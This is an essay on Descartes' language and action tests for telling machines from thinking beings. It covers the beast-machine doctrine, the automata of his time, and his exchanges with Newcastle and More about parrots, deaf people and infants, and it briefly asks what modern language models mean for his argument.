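# Descartes' Language Test and the Early Modern Case That Speech Marks a Thinking Being

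## Why Descartes asked how a machine could be told from a person

René Descartes (1596–1650), the French philosopher and mathematician, proposed the language test in Part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637) as a way to tell a thinking being from a machine by what it can do with words. He accepted that a machine might utter words, but held that it could never arrange them to answer whatever people said in its presence. He concluded that speech is the sign by which we know that a body has a mind. He also proposed an action test, based on whether a creature can act suitably in all the situations of life. He applied both tests to animals and judged that they failed.

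Conversations with language models now bear directly on this argument. Developers train these programs on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and usually train them further to hold conversations. The programs reply to questions that nobody foresaw, mostly in sentences that nobody wrote for them beforehand.

Whether this refutes Descartes depends on what he was claiming. He may have meant that there is verbal behaviour no machine will ever show, in which case a program that talks well enough would prove him wrong. Or he may have meant that a machine's words, however good, cannot come from thoughts it means to express, as ours do. Such a program might not refute that claim, because it concerns how the words are produced. The passage in the *Discourse* is short, and people have read it both ways. Descartes thought a body could do a surprising amount without a mind, and one has to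 know how much to judge between the readings.

### Three souls and two substances

When Descartes was young, university philosophers explained the behaviour of living things by their souls. They used "soul" to mean whatever makes a body alive and gives it its characteristic powers, so plants had souls as well as people. Hatfield, in *Animals* (2008), traces the scheme from Aristotle to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, whose version was still the common one in the 1630s. In this scheme, plants have a vegetative soul, by which they feed, grow and reproduce. Animals have a sensitive soul, which adds sensation and movement to the vegetative powers. Human beings have a rational soul, which adds intellect and free will to all of these.

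Aquinas used this scheme in his theology. He held that the vegetative and sensitive powers work only through bodily organs, and concluded that the souls of plants and animals perish with their bodies. Reason, he thought, has no organ of its own, so the rational soul could outlast the body, even though in this life reason depends on the imagination, which has an organ in the brain. On this account, animals see, feel and want things but do not reason about them.

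Descartes got rid of the two lower souls. His *Meditations* (1641) allows only two kinds of created substance (things that can exist on their own), matter and mind. Matter is extended in space and has only shape, size, position and motion. One piece of it moves only because another has pushed it. Minds think and take up no space. The meaning of "soul" narrows as a result, and Jonathan Bennett remarks in his glossary to the *Selected Correspondence of René Descartes* (2013) that Descartes' word for soul, *âme*, does not obviously mean anything different from his word for mind.

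The category of thought, on the other hand, widens to include willing. It also includes feeling a pain or seeing a colour because, as Hatfield explains, Descartes made sensation depend on the understanding. In June 1640 he wrote to Marin Mersenne, his chief correspondent, that he had explained all the outward movements that accompany pain in us, and that in animals these movements occur without the pain.

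Descartes left no place for animals between minds and mere matter. Aquinas could say that a dog feels but does not reason. For Descartes, feeling anything requires a mind, so a dog without a mind is a material thing like any other.

### What a machine was in the 1630s

Descartes explained the dog's behaviour as one explains a clock. A clock or a mill has a source of motion, such as a falling weight or flowing water, and its parts are shaped and arranged so that this motion strikes the hour or grinds corn. Nothing in the machine needs to know what it is doing. Descartes usually called this arrangement of parts the "disposition of organs", and he thought it fitted a machine for one particular action.

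Descartes' readers knew machines that did much more than keep time. The historian Jessica Riskin's *Frolicsome Engines* (2016) describes many of them, including mechanical Christs in churches that rolled their eyes and frowned, and hydraulic figures in great houses that soaked the guests. These were so common by 1580–81 that the essayist Michel de Montaigne grew bored with them while travelling through Europe. From about 1600, engineers controlled automatic organs and moving figures with a pinned cylinder, a barrel studded like the one in a music box, which let a single machine run through a long series of movements.

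Some twenty years after Montaigne's tour, Henri IV of France hired the Italian engineer Tomaso Francini to build water-driven grottoes at the royal palace of Saint-Germain-en-Laye, outside Paris. The mechanical figures included Mercury playing a trumpet, Perseus freeing Andromeda, blacksmiths and weavers. Descartes lived in the town for a while as a young man, according to History Today's *God's Machines*, and Riskin thinks he almost certainly saw the grottoes. This is a reasonable inference, but the figures she lists are not the ones he describes, and *Wonders never cease* (2001), an essay on Renaissance fountains, instead treats the garden machinery of Salomon and Isaac de Caus as a model for Descartes' clockwork picture of the body.

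Descartes describes the garden, whichever one he had in mind, in the work English readers usually know as the *Treatise on Man*, which George MacDonald Ross translates as the *Treatise on the Human Being*. When visitors enter a grotto, they tread on flagstones that make a bathing Diana hide among the reeds. If they go after her, a Neptune comes forward and threatens them with his trident, and if they turn another way, a sea monster squirts water in their faces. The visitors' steps set off the machinery, and the layout of the pipes determines what happens next.

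These machines respond to people. Riskin contrasts Descartes with Edgar Allan Poe, who in 1836 assumed that a machine could not answer an opponent's moves at chess. Descartes also writes that water power alone can make the garden figures "play instruments or utter words", depending on how the pipes are laid. He had therefore accepted that machines could talk before he published the language test, and the test does not rule out machines that utter words on cue.

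### The statue that breathes and walks

Descartes wrote the *Treatise* in the early 1630s but withheld it after the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo. In Part V of the *Discourse* he says only that "certain considerations" keep him from publishing it. It came out after his death, in Latin in 1662 and in French in 1664.

Descartes asks the reader to suppose that God makes a statue of earth, as like a human body as possible inside and out, and at first puts no soul in it. He began with a finished body because, as he explains in the *Discourse*, he did not yet know enough to show how nature produces animals. A fire without light burns in the statue's heart, with the same sort of heat as hay that has been heaped up damp. This fire takes the place of the vegetative soul. It drives the blood, whose finest and quickest parts rise into the brain and form the "animal spirits", a very subtle wind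 or flame. Despite their name, the spirits are purely material.

Descartes describes the nerves as hollow tubes containing fine threads that stretch from the sense organs to the brain. An object that strikes a sense organ tugs on the threads, which pull open pores on the inner surface of the brain. The spirits then rush through those pores and down the nerves into the muscles, which change shape and move the limb. He explains memory as a kind of wear, in which spirits flowing between the fibres of the brain widen the gaps, so the same pattern can form again when the object is gone. He compares the body to the royal fountains part by part, with the nerves as pipes, the spirits as water, the heart as the source, and objects in the outside world as the visitors on the flagstones.

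The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes and the Pineal Gland* quotes Descartes' own list of the functions he explained mechanically: digestion, heartbeat, growth, breathing, waking and sleeping, the reception of light and sound, the stamping of "ideas" on imagination and memory, the appetites and passions, and the movements of all the limbs. (An "idea" here is a pattern in the spirits as they leave the pineal gland, a small organ in the middle of the brain.) Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, adds that when the statue burns its hand, tears come, its face wrinkles and its voice is ready to cry out. It also goes after what is good for it and avoids what is harmful. Hatfield, in *The Passions of the soul and Descartes's machine psychology*, calls this a purely mechanistic psychology of sensory, motor and low-level cognitive functions. It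 covers the functions once assigned to the sensitive soul.

In a passage on memory, Descartes goes further and writes that such a machine, with no soul in it, can come to imitate all the movements of real men. The context suggests he meant something narrower, perhaps that the machine picks up movements it has been exposed to. Taken literally, the sentence would contradict his later claim about outputs, although a movement of the limbs is not an answer to a question. It does show that he was not inclined to underrate machines.

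In the *Treatise*, Descartes promised to treat the body, then the soul, then their union, but the text stops at the end of the body. He says only where the soul would sit: in the brain, like the man in charge of the fountains, who must be in the control pit to start, stop or redirect the flow. By the *Discourse* he had grown wary of such comparisons. He says there that a soul lodged in the body like a pilot in a ship might move the limbs, but would not have sensations and appetites like ours. The *Treatise* therefore lists many things that need no mind, but leaves open which things need one.

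### From the statue to the question

People do many things the way the statue does them. Our hearts beat, our hands fly up to protect our heads, and severed heads, as the *Discourse* notes, briefly go on moving and bite the earth. According to Newman, Descartes counted even some walking, singing and talking as mechanical, when done out of habit. The same movement can therefore have either of two causes. In a letter to the English philosopher Henry More, Descartes identified these as the mind and the force of the spirits acting through the organs. Newman compares this to a row of dominoes, in which the last may fall the same way whether a lever or a person's deliberate push toppled the first.

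Descartes' claim that animals act without awareness was useful against Montaigne, who had argued that animals which act as we do must have faculties like ours. But it also made it harder to explain how we know that other people have minds. The philosopher Pierre Gassendi, in his objections to the *Meditations*, complained that Descartes explained animals by "blind impulse" and then explained similar behaviour in people by something quite different. If a sheep can run from a wolf without being aware of it, my neighbour might run without being aware of it too. I know my own thinking directly, but I have only behaviour to go on with everyone else, and Descartes had argued that most behaviour is no evidence of a mind.

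In Part V of the *Discourse*, Descartes says that if someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape, we would have no means of telling it from a real ape. If someone built a machine in human shape that imitated our actions as far as it practically could, the two tests would still let us tell it from a real person.

Descartes' remarks about the ape lead to the beast-machine doctrine, the view that animals are bodies without minds, whose behaviour is wholly mechanical. The two tests do not establish this alone, because his scholastic readers already agreed that animals cannot reason but still believed that they feel. In Newman's reconstruction, the rest of the argument begins with the claim that mechanical causes are enough to explain everything animals do that does not look like reasoning. The tests then support the claim that mechanical causes also best explain what does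 look like reasoning. Animal souls therefore explain nothing, and one should not suppose things that explain nothing.

Contemporaries doubted the first step. The theologian Antoine Arnauld found it incredible at first sight that light from a wolf's body, entering a sheep's eye, could make the sheep run without the help of any soul. Another group of objectors offered to bet Descartes anything he liked that it was impossible. Their doubts were partly understandable, since the *Discourse* works out only the heart and the circulation, and they could not read the manuscript that contained the detailed case. Newman says that readers today more or less take for granted how much physiology can explain, and so miss how much Descartes was asking people to accept.

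Scholars still dispute how far Descartes meant his doctrine about animals to go. John Cottingham and others think he denied animals reason but left them some sensory awareness. Newman argues against this, and Hatfield also starts from the harsher reading, on which animals lack sensory awareness too. The end of the *Treatise* supports this reading, because Descartes there explicitly denies that the machine has a sensitive soul.

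### What hung on the answer

Descartes' interest in the difference between people and animals was religious as well as scientific. At the close of Part V, he writes that, after the denial of God, no error does more to lead weak minds from virtue than the belief that animals have souls of the same nature as ours. Anyone who believes this will think that we have no more to hope or fear after this life than "flies and ants". He argues that once we see how far animals differ from us, we better understand the reasons for thinking that our soul is wholly independent of the body, and so need not die with it. Since we observe nothing else that could destroy the soul, we naturally judge it immortal.

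Other philosophers denied that thinking requires an immaterial soul. The ancient atomists thought the mind was made of very fine matter. Thomas Hobbes, Descartes' contemporary, held that human thinking is done by the imagination, which everyone agreed animals have too. He thought people differ from animals because they have acquired language, which gives the imagination more to work with. Hobbes therefore agreed with Descartes that speech distinguishes humans, but he did not think it was a sign of an immaterial soul.

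Descartes also had a difficulty that Aquinas did not. He held that every soul is an immaterial thinker, so he could not say that animals have perishable souls. Any soul they had would live for ever. He uses this as an argument in a letter of November 1646 to the Marquess of Newcastle (passage reprinted on the weblog Animal Ethics, 2004). He concedes there that, because animals' organs are not very different from ours, one may conjecture that some thought, of a much less perfect kind, goes with them. He replies that they would then have immortal souls like us. He thinks this unlikely, since anyone who granted such a soul to one kind of animal would have to grant it to every kind, and oysters and sponges seem to him far too imperfect to have one. This reply is weak, because one could grant a mind to a dog and refuse it to a sponge on the evidence of what each of them does, which is how Descartes'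 own tests separate a person from an ape.

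## The argument from how machines are built

Descartes sets out both tests in one long passage near the end of Part V of the *Discours de la méthode*. In Project Gutenberg's French text, he calls them "deux moyens très certains" (two very certain means) of telling a machine from a person. The names "language test" and "action test" come from the philosopher Keith Gunderson's *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, And Machines* (1964).

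Descartes supports each test with a sentence beginning "car" ("for"). He defends the action test with an argument about how machines are built, but for the language test he reports only what we can and cannot conceive.

### What Descartes grants and what he denies

Descartes begins the language test by claiming that machines could never use words or other signs, putting them together as we do to declare our thoughts to others. Because he includes "other signs", the test also covers machines that write or gesture. The page *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*, which gives the passage in Massey's translation, labels this the "intuitive uncritical formulation". This formulation concerns what we use words for, which a bystander cannot observe directly.

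Descartes then grants that we can easily conceive of a machine that utters words, even words that suit what someone has just done to its body. If you touch it in one place, it asks what you want to say to it, and if you touch it in another, it cries out that you are hurting it. A touch triggers these replies, just as a footstep on a flagstone triggers the garden figures.

Descartes accepts that a machine's words can be "à propos" (to the point), and he does not seem to rule out novelty. Just before this passage he says that the imagination, which he counts among the workings of the soulless body, can change the patterns it receives "diversement" (variously) and compose new ones from them.

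Descartes says we cannot conceive of a machine that arranges its words in various ways to answer the sense of everything people say in its presence. The page with Massey's translation calls this the "critical formulation". Translators render its key phrases, and those of the action test, differently.

| French | Older translation | Bennett | Massey |
|---|---|---|---|
| les arrange diversement | arrange them variously | produce different sequences of words | arrange words so diversely |
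| répondre au sens | appositely to reply | give an appropriately meaningful answer | respond to the meaning |
| tout ce qui se dira | what is said | whatever is said | all that might be said |
| les plus hébétés | of the lowest grade of intellect | the dullest | the most stupid |
| par connoissance | from knowledge | through understanding | through understanding |
| moralement impossible | morally impossible | practically impossible | morally impossible |

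The translators differ most over "répondre au sens". In the French, "sens" refers to the meaning of what people say to the machine, and Massey's translation preserves this. Bennett applies it to the machine's answer instead. The older translator requires only an apposite reply and omits "everything".

A listener can judge whether a reply is apposite without knowing how the machine produced it. Answering the sense of a remark may also require that the reply depend on what the remark means and not just on how it sounds. "What time is it?" and "Is it late?" sound different but call for much the same answer, while "Is it cold?" may call for different answers when asked about the soup and about the weather. The machine that Descartes grants is possible speaks in response to touch, which has no meaning to interpret, so it never faces this problem. His wording leaves open whether he means that a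 machine will fail to give apposite replies or that its replies will not depend on what remarks mean.

### Why the dullest human being sets the standard

The machine only has to match the dullest people, because a test that required eloquence would class everyone else with the machines.

Descartes also gives a theoretical reason in Part I of the *Discourse*. He is inclined to believe that reason exists whole and complete in each of us, because it alone makes us human and distinguishes us from the animals. He is following what he calls the common opinion of philosophers, that a quality which comes in degrees cannot mark the difference between one species and another. People differ in quickness, imagination and memory, so some talk much better than others, but all have reason. He regards oratory as a gift, and thinks that those who reason best and order their thoughts most clearly are the most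 persuasive, even if they speak only a provincial dialect.

The test requires relevant answers on a very wide range of subjects, but the answers can be poor. A dull person may answer foolishly, but can say something relevant about the weather, a debt or a toothache, and can then respond to an objection. A machine that recited fine verses but could not respond to a plain question would fail.

This does not fit perfectly with the rest of Part V, where Descartes says that it takes very little reason to be able to speak, which sounds as though reason came in amounts. He could reply that he means speech requires little *use* of reason, since he says in Part I that having a good mind matters less than using it well, but he does not make this reply.

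### Why every machine must fail somewhere

Descartes begins the action test with another concession. Machines might do many things as well as any of us, or perhaps better. But they would "infailliblement", without fail, fall short in others, and from these failures we would discover that they acted only from the disposition of their organs and not from knowledge. His argument has four steps:

1. Reason is a universal instrument, which can serve in every kind of situation.
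2. Organs need a particular disposition for each particular action.
3. It is morally impossible for one machine to contain enough different organs to act in all the situations of life as our reason makes us act.
4. So every machine will fail somewhere.

To get from step 2 to step 3, Descartes must assume that life presents more kinds of situations than any machine has organs to handle. He does not estimate either number.

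The claims about organs are enough to show that every machine will fail in some situation. Descartes needs the premise that reason is a universal instrument to show that such failures distinguish machines from people. If reason also failed in some kinds of situation, a machine's failures would not set it apart. People often fail, so he presumably means that reason gives us something sensible to try in any situation, not that we always succeed.

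### The clock that beats us at telling the time

Descartes next applies the action test to animals. He observes that many animals show more "industrie" (something like practical intelligence, according to Massey's translation) than we do in some of their actions, but none at all in many others. If their superior skills came from a mind, he argues, they would have more mind than any of us and would do better at everything. He concludes that they have no mind, and that nature acts in them according to the disposition of their organs. He compares this to a clock, which is made only of wheels and springs but can measure time more accurately than we can with all our "prudence".

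The clock's accuracy counts against its having a mind only when we also consider everything it cannot do. If the clock told the time by reasoning, and did so better than we do, its reason would help it with other tasks too, because reason is universal. It can do nothing else, so something much narrower than reason must explain its accuracy. Descartes would therefore not conclude that a machine has a mind because it outdid us at one task.

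Descartes assumes too quickly that if animals outdid us at one task by reasoning, they would outdo us at everything. One person may have a better memory than another and slower wits, and nobody concludes that either of them lacks a mind. Descartes can answer this only by relying on his view that reason is whole in anyone who has it, so that an animal with any reason would show some sense in everything it did. Someone who thinks that reason comes in parts or degrees can reply that the animal has a little and can apply it to only a few problems.

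### A test of principles or of common sense

Commentators disagree about what ability the action test detects. Erion (2001), in *The cartesian test for automatism*, reports that the test is traditionally taken to determine whether an agent is acting on principles, but he argues that it is best understood as a test of common sense. He thinks that, understood this way, it is stronger than Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by written conversation. He suggests that artificial intelligence researchers consider using Descartes' test as a guide.

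Much of the passage supports Erion. Descartes writes of "toutes les occurrences de la vie", everything that comes up in life, and most of that is ordinary: a door sticks, a guest arrives early, it starts to rain. People deal with such things without consulting a principle. Part I also supports Erion, because Descartes there treats "reason" and "good sense" as two names for the power of judging well, which he thinks everyone has equally. The traditional reading has support too, since Descartes says the machine's failures show that it does not act from knowledge, which is a stronger claim than that it copes badly. The two readings are compatible if we look for common sense in the machine's behaviour and take knowledge to be what would have explained it.

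Erion's label is modern, however. In Part V, Descartes uses "sens commun" for the part of the brain that receives patterns from the senses, and the soulless body has this part too.

### Impossible for practical purposes

"Moralement" has a practical sense here, not an ethical one. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes explains the related idea of moral certainty. Something is morally certain when it is sure enough for everyday purposes, even though it might be false given what God has the power to do. It is absolutely certain when we judge that it could not possibly be otherwise, as with mathematical demonstrations.

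Descartes gives two examples of moral certainty. People who have never been to Rome do not doubt that it is a town in Italy, although everyone who told them so might have been wrong. In the second example, someone tries to read a coded letter by replacing each A with B, each B with C, and so on. If Latin words appear, the reader will not doubt that this is the right solution. The writer might have used another code and meant something else, but this is too improbable to believe. The French edition, whose additions Project Gutenberg's *Selections from the Principles of Philosophy* prints in brackets, adds that this is especially improbable when the message contains many words.

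By analogy with moral certainty, something is morally impossible when it is so improbable that we can rule it out in practice, although it involves no contradiction. The action test fits this definition because it also depends on numbers. A longer coded message makes it less credible that a solution fits by accident. Similarly, a wider range of situations makes it less credible that a machine has an organ ready for each of them.

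Newman points out that Descartes had already contrasted moral with metaphysical certainty in Part IV of the *Discourse*, seven years before the *Principles*, and had said there that we cannot doubt morally certain things without being extravagant. Newman also thinks that Descartes settles for less than metaphysical certainty when he discusses animals in Part V. If so, the "very certain" means are certain enough to act on, but they are not proofs.

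Moral impossibility does not limit God, which is awkward for Descartes' argument. Massey's translation inserts "God-made" before "humanlike machines", and the context gives this some support, since Descartes has just described the body as a machine made by God and far better than anything people could invent. He never says that God could not make a machine with enough organs to pass the language test. Perhaps he thought that God had not made any, but he does not say that either.

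Before discussing certainty in the *Principles*, Descartes observes that a craftsman could make two equally reliable clocks that look the same from outside but have quite different wheels inside. He concedes that God could likewise have produced everything we see in many different ways, so we cannot be sure of a hidden cause from its visible effects. The action test partly avoids this problem by looking for failures. Different behaviour gives us some reason to think that two things work differently, but the clock example suggests that we should be much less confident that two things work alike because they behave alike.

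### Whether the argument covers speech

Speaking is a kind of action, so we can try to apply the same argument to the language test. Each remark made to the machine is a situation, and each suitable reply is an action that needs its own disposition. People can say indefinitely many things, so no machine could hold enough replies. Descartes' examples suggest that he had something like this in mind, because touching each place on the machine's body produces its own utterance. On this interpretation the language test is a special case of the action test, and it is especially demanding because a conversation can pass through many kinds of situation in a short time.

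Descartes does not say this. After the language test, he says only that we can easily conceive of a machine that responds to touch, but not ("mais non pas") of one that answers the sense of everything said in its presence. Our failure to conceive of something is weak evidence that it cannot happen, especially when we know only a few simple examples of its kind.

Descartes made a similar point when defending a mechanical account of the body. In his *Description of the Human Body*, which Newman quotes, he says that we wrongly credit the soul with all our movements partly because we are ignorant of anatomy and mechanics. Since we consider only the outside of the body, we have never imagined that it has enough organs to move by itself in all the ways we observe. A critic could similarly object that Descartes had never imagined a machine with enough parts to use language as we do.

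If we borrow the premises of the action test, we get a weaker conclusion than the one Descartes states. He says that machines could "never" use words as we do, but the borrowed argument shows at most that this is impossible for practical purposes. It also shows only that a machine could not store enough replies, not that a machine that somehow stored them would fail to answer the sense of what people said to it.

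### One disposition for each action

The key premise is that organs need a particular disposition for each particular action. If one arrangement of parts could instead produce suitable behaviour in many different situations, including some that its maker never thought of, a machine would not need more organs to meet more situations. Descartes could then no longer infer that it must fail somewhere. The machine might even be a universal instrument itself.

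The premise does not follow from what Descartes means by a machine. The philosopher Wheeler explains that, for Descartes, a process is mechanistic if its events follow one another in a law-like way through blind physical causation. This definition leaves open how many different things one mechanism can do.

Descartes does not argue for the premise either, at least in the *Discourse*. It was a reasonable generalisation from the machines of his time, such as the pinned cylinder, which needs a pin for every movement.

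But Descartes also held views that make the premise harder to defend. In the *Principles*, he says that he recognises no difference between artificial machines and natural bodies, except that artificial ones mostly have parts big enough for us to perceive, since people have to make them. Nature's parts are almost always too small to see, and he points out that anyone who thinks matter can be divided indefinitely must accept that parts could be this small. A body therefore has room for an enormous number of organs. If a machine still cannot have enough of them, it must be because nobody could plausibly arrange so many in the right way.

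It is also unclear whether we should count organs or dispositions. In the French, Descartes says that a machine could not have enough different *organs*, while Massey's translation has "organs and dispositions". The two counts are equal if each organ can only ever do one thing, but if an organ can take on different dispositions at different times, the number of organs does not determine how many things the machine can do. Descartes' own account of memory as wear in the brain already allows a body's dispositions to change with use.

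Descartes' reply to Arnauld's objections to the *Meditations* raises a more serious difficulty. In a passage that Newman quotes, he says that our bodies can make a movement only if they contain all the organs that would let a machine make the same movement. On his account, the mind moves our limbs indirectly, by controlling the animal spirits, which are by nature equally suited to a great variety of actions. A human body must therefore contain the organs for making the sounds of every sentence its owner ever speaks, and a perfect mechanical copy would contain them too.

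So the copy would have the means to say the right thing, but would lack whatever selects the right thing to say on each occasion. Descartes attributes this selection to the mind, and assumes that matter alone could do it only with a separate arrangement for every case. Whether this assumption is true depends on what kinds of machine are possible, including language models. A machine that chose its words by a more general method would refute it, even if the machine talked badly.

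## The evidence from parrots, deaf people and the insane

Descartes' argument about organs gives a reason to expect every machine to fail somewhere, but it does not show that any animal does. He relied on observation for that. Montaigne had also relied on observation, but he considered many of the same animals and concluded that they reason.

### Montaigne's rule

In the *Apology for Raymond Sebond*, Montaigne argued that "we must infer from like results like faculties", a line Newman quotes. People use judgement to choose a home and to govern a city. Swallows pick one nesting place out of a thousand, and honeybees keep an orderly society, so Montaigne thought we should credit them with judgement too. In a revised edition he added that richer results show richer faculties, which would mean that some animals reason better than we do. By the same rule, he took the talking of magpies and parrots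 as a sign of an inward power of reason.

Descartes accepted that animals behave like people but denied that similar behavior must have a similar cause, because on his view the same movement can come from a mind or from the animal spirits alone. He needed something that all people do and no animal does, and he had to show that the difference did not come from some minor fact of anatomy.

### Birds with voices and people without them

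In Part V of the *Discourse*, Descartes says that nobody is too dull or stupid to put words together and make their thoughts understood, and that no other animal can do it. He counts the "insensés", people who have lost their reason, among those who can. The older translation calls them "idiots".

Descartes uses two cases to argue that a lack of organs does not explain why animals don't speak. Magpies and parrots can utter words as we do, but cannot speak in a way that shows they understand what they say. People born deaf lack the use of the organs that others speak with, at least as much as animals do, yet they regularly invent signs and use them to explain their thoughts to those who are usually with them and have time to learn their language.

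Parrots and deaf people provide a natural experiment on whether conversation depends on having a voice. Parrots have voices but cannot converse, while deaf people who do not speak can, so a voice is neither sufficient nor necessary for conversation.

The parrot has a voice like ours but not a brain or an upbringing like ours. Descartes himself thought that the brain directs the spirits to the tongue, so a body could have a good voice and the wrong brain for talking. Yet he concludes that parrots have no thoughts because they do not converse despite having the organs of speech, without considering the rest of the body. To close this gap, he has to add that no arrangement of a brain could produce conversation. The argument about organs was meant to establish that, so the parrot cannot independently support the argument.

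Deaf people are better evidence. Someone who has never heard speech cannot be echoing it, so their signs are not imitation of the kind parrots produce. Their signs also show that thoughts can be expressed without a voice. A dog or an ape may have the wrong throat for words, a point that La Mettrie would reopen in the case of apes, but it can still gesture, so its throat alone does not explain its lack of language. The evidence is not conclusive, because deaf people grow up among relatives who gesture to them and want to understand them. They also have human brains, so a materialist can say that the brain makes the difference.

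### The cleverest parrot and the most stupid child

Descartes next compares the best animals with the least able people. Animals of one species differ in how much they can learn, just as people do, and he thinks that speaking takes very little reason. He therefore finds it incredible that the most perfect ape or parrot cannot speak as well as the most stupid child, or at least as well as a child with a damaged brain, unless the souls of animals are wholly different from ours.

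This comparison allows for differences in intelligence, since it sets the most capable animals against the least capable humans. But the two groups could fall on the same scale without overlapping, as mice and horses do in size. Animals might have some reason, but less than speech requires.

Descartes would answer that speech requires hardly any reason, because even very dull people talk. But perhaps they talk because humans have a particular aptitude for language that does not depend much on how clever they are. In that case, we could learn little from a dull person's conversation about how much general reason speech requires, and a clever ape might be silent because it lacks that aptitude.

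The insane still talk even though their reasoning is disordered, so a speaker does not have to think well. Nine years later, Descartes explained what he took this to mean.

### Which signs count

Descartes answered Montaigne and his disciple Pierre Charron in a letter to William Cavendish, the Marquess of Newcastle, on 23 November 1646. Both had said that some human beings differ more from one another than a human being differs from an animal. Descartes replied that no animal has ever been so perfect as to use a sign to tell other animals something unrelated to its passions, and that no human being is so imperfect as not to do so.

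Descartes says that words or other signs are the only outward actions that can assure an observer that a body contains a soul with thoughts. They must be about the subjects that come up ("à propos des sujets qui se présentent") and unrelated to any passion (*Œuvres*, vol. 4). Scholars disagree about whether he meant that speech can prove the presence of a mind, as this passage seems to imply.

Descartes explains that he says "other signs" because deaf people use signs as we use the voice. The signs must bear on the subjects that come up, which excludes the talk of parrots but not that of mad people, who speak about what comes up even though they do not follow reason. The signs must also not express a passion, which excludes cries of joy or sadness and anything people can train an animal to do.

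Descartes gives the example of a magpie taught to say good day to its mistress when it sees her coming. He says this can be done only by making the word the movement of one of the bird's passions. If she has always given it a treat for saying the word, the word will express its hope of eating. He says that the tricks of dogs, horses and monkeys are likewise movements of fear, hope or joy, which they can perform without any thought. Years earlier, in a letter of 1630 that Newman quotes, he had similarly reckoned that a dog whipped five or six times to the sound of a violin would howl and run away when it next heard the music.

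The test depends mainly on the condition about passions. Descartes had already granted in the *Discourse* that a machine could say something relevant when touched. The magpie's greeting is also relevant, since its mistress has just arrived, so the bird would pass a test that asked only whether its words suited the occasion.

But people also speak from hope and fear. A hungry child who asks for bread is expressing a passion, and Descartes can hardly mean that this is not speech. He must mean that the child can also talk about things that serve no appetite, such as why the moon changes shape. If so, his condition that speech not express a passion applies to the whole range of what someone says, and a single remark settles very little. A creature that thought only about food, danger and its young would never pass, yet its silence on other subjects might come from narrow interests just as well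 as from having no mind.

The case of the insane also helps clarify what Descartes takes speech to show. In the *Discourse*, he concludes from animals' lack of speech that they have no reason at all. In the letter, he says that mad people's talk does not follow reason but still shows that they have thoughts. The two statements are consistent if mad people have reason but use it badly, which is also how Part I of the *Discourse* explains differences in understanding. An observer who hears nonsense that is relevant to the topic should therefore conclude that the speaker has a mind.

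### Gassendi's complaint

The letter also bears on Gassendi's complaint that Descartes treated people and animals unequally. Descartes tells Newcastle that animals imitate or surpass us only in actions that our thought does not guide. His usual examples include walking and shielding our heads in a fall. Here he adds sleepwalkers, who are said to swim across rivers they would drown in if awake.

In these cases Descartes gives people and animals the same explanation, but he treats them differently when the action looks planned. In his view, a farmer who stores grain for the winter is thinking ahead and a squirrel that stores nuts is not. The storing is much alike in both, so it cannot justify the distinction. Descartes can point out that the farmer could tell us what the grain is for, and could also discuss its price or his neighbour's barn. The distinction then depends almost entirely on the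 evidence from speech, and if that evidence is poor, Gassendi is right to complain.

### More's begging parrot

Henry More first wrote to Descartes on 11 December 1648, in a Latin letter printed in the fifth volume of Descartes' *Œuvres*. He admired nearly all of Descartes' philosophy but recoiled from what he called the murderous opinion that robs animals of life and feeling and turns them into marble statues and machines.

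More first asks how parrots or magpies could imitate our words unless they heard us and perceived by their senses what we say. He knows Descartes' reply, that the birds do not understand the words, but asks why they should not understand well enough what they themselves want, which is the food their masters give them for this trick. He says they think they are begging, because their chatter so often gets them what they wish for. More also describes a hungry dog that has stolen something. It slips away as if it knew what it had done, greets nobody, keeps its head down and turned aside, and takes care to avoid punishment. He cannot see how the dog could behave this way without some inner consciousness of the deed. He concedes that the many stories of clever animals may not prove that they reason, but thinks they prove at least sensation and memory.

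Descartes answered More on 5 February 1649. He does not deny animals sensation, so far as it depends on a bodily organ. On this account the parrot hears, in the sense that the sound moves its ears and brain, and this is enough to explain how it copies us. He says that the cunning of dogs and foxes does not trouble him, and that he can easily explain everything animals do for food or sex or from fear by the structure of their bodies. He does not say how. The guilty dog presumably acts from fear, but More had asked about its caution as well as its flight, and Descartes explains neither.

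Descartes and More agreed that a begging parrot speaks when it hopes for a titbit, and Descartes had described almost the same behaviour to Newcastle two years earlier. More thought that a bird that wants food and talks to get it already understands something. Descartes thought that the want was a movement in the bird's body and that the word was part of the same movement. Since both expected the same behaviour, they could not find out who was right by watching the bird.

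Descartes half admits this. He considers it established that we cannot prove that animals think, but he does not believe we can prove that they do not, because the human mind does not reach into their hearts. He therefore asks which is more probable. The only argument he finds for animal thought is one he had conceded to Newcastle, that animals have organs like ours, and here he names the eyes, ears and tongues. Against it, he says that in convulsions the body moves vigorously in spite of the mind. He also argues that since people can make automata, nature can be expected to make better ones. Finally, he repeats his argument about immortal souls, with worms, flies and caterpillars in place of oysters and sponges.

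His main reason, however, is speech. All people use it, he says, even those who have no tongue, but no animal has ever indicated by sound or gesture anything that relates to thought alone and not to natural impulse. He calls speech the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body. In April 1649 he applied this to dogs, and argued that we should distinguish tail-wagging sharply from speech because it accompanies a passion.

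Henry More suspected that theology had led Descartes to this view, since Descartes would have had to consider any animal soul immortal. More asked why he had not accepted immortal animal souls, as Pythagoras and Plato had, instead of an unheard-of doctrine that fits so badly with what we see. Descartes replied, alluding to Pythagoras' followers, that his opinion was not so much cruel to animals as kind to people, since it clears those who eat meat of suspicion of crime. That might make the opinion welcome, but it isn't evidence that the opinion is true.

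### Infants, who do not speak either

More wrote again in March 1649, objecting, in Bennett's summary, that Descartes' reasons for denying thought to animals apply equally to infants. Newman similarly accuses Descartes of special pleading, since he expects animals to speak without prompting, although some competent people seem to speak only when spoken to and infants do not speak at all.

Descartes answered that he would not judge infants to have minds if he did not see that they have the same nature as adults, whereas animals never develop far enough to show any certain sign of thought. Newman takes this to mean that one speaking member of a species may be enough to keep the others from being judged machines. Descartes' remark about the best ape and the most stupid child also suggests this, since there he asks for only one outstanding ape.

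This is a good answer for infants, because most of them will talk in a few years. It is weaker for a person who never speaks or makes signs. We then have to infer the mind from the kind of body the person was born with, and Descartes does not let us infer a mind in a dog from its eyes and ears. He would say that human nature includes reason and a dog's does not. But his grounds for saying so are the people who speak and his view in Part I that reason is whole in every one of us. His claim that no human being is so imperfect as not to use signs therefore rests partly on what he has seen and partly on what his theory requires.

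### How much anyone had seen

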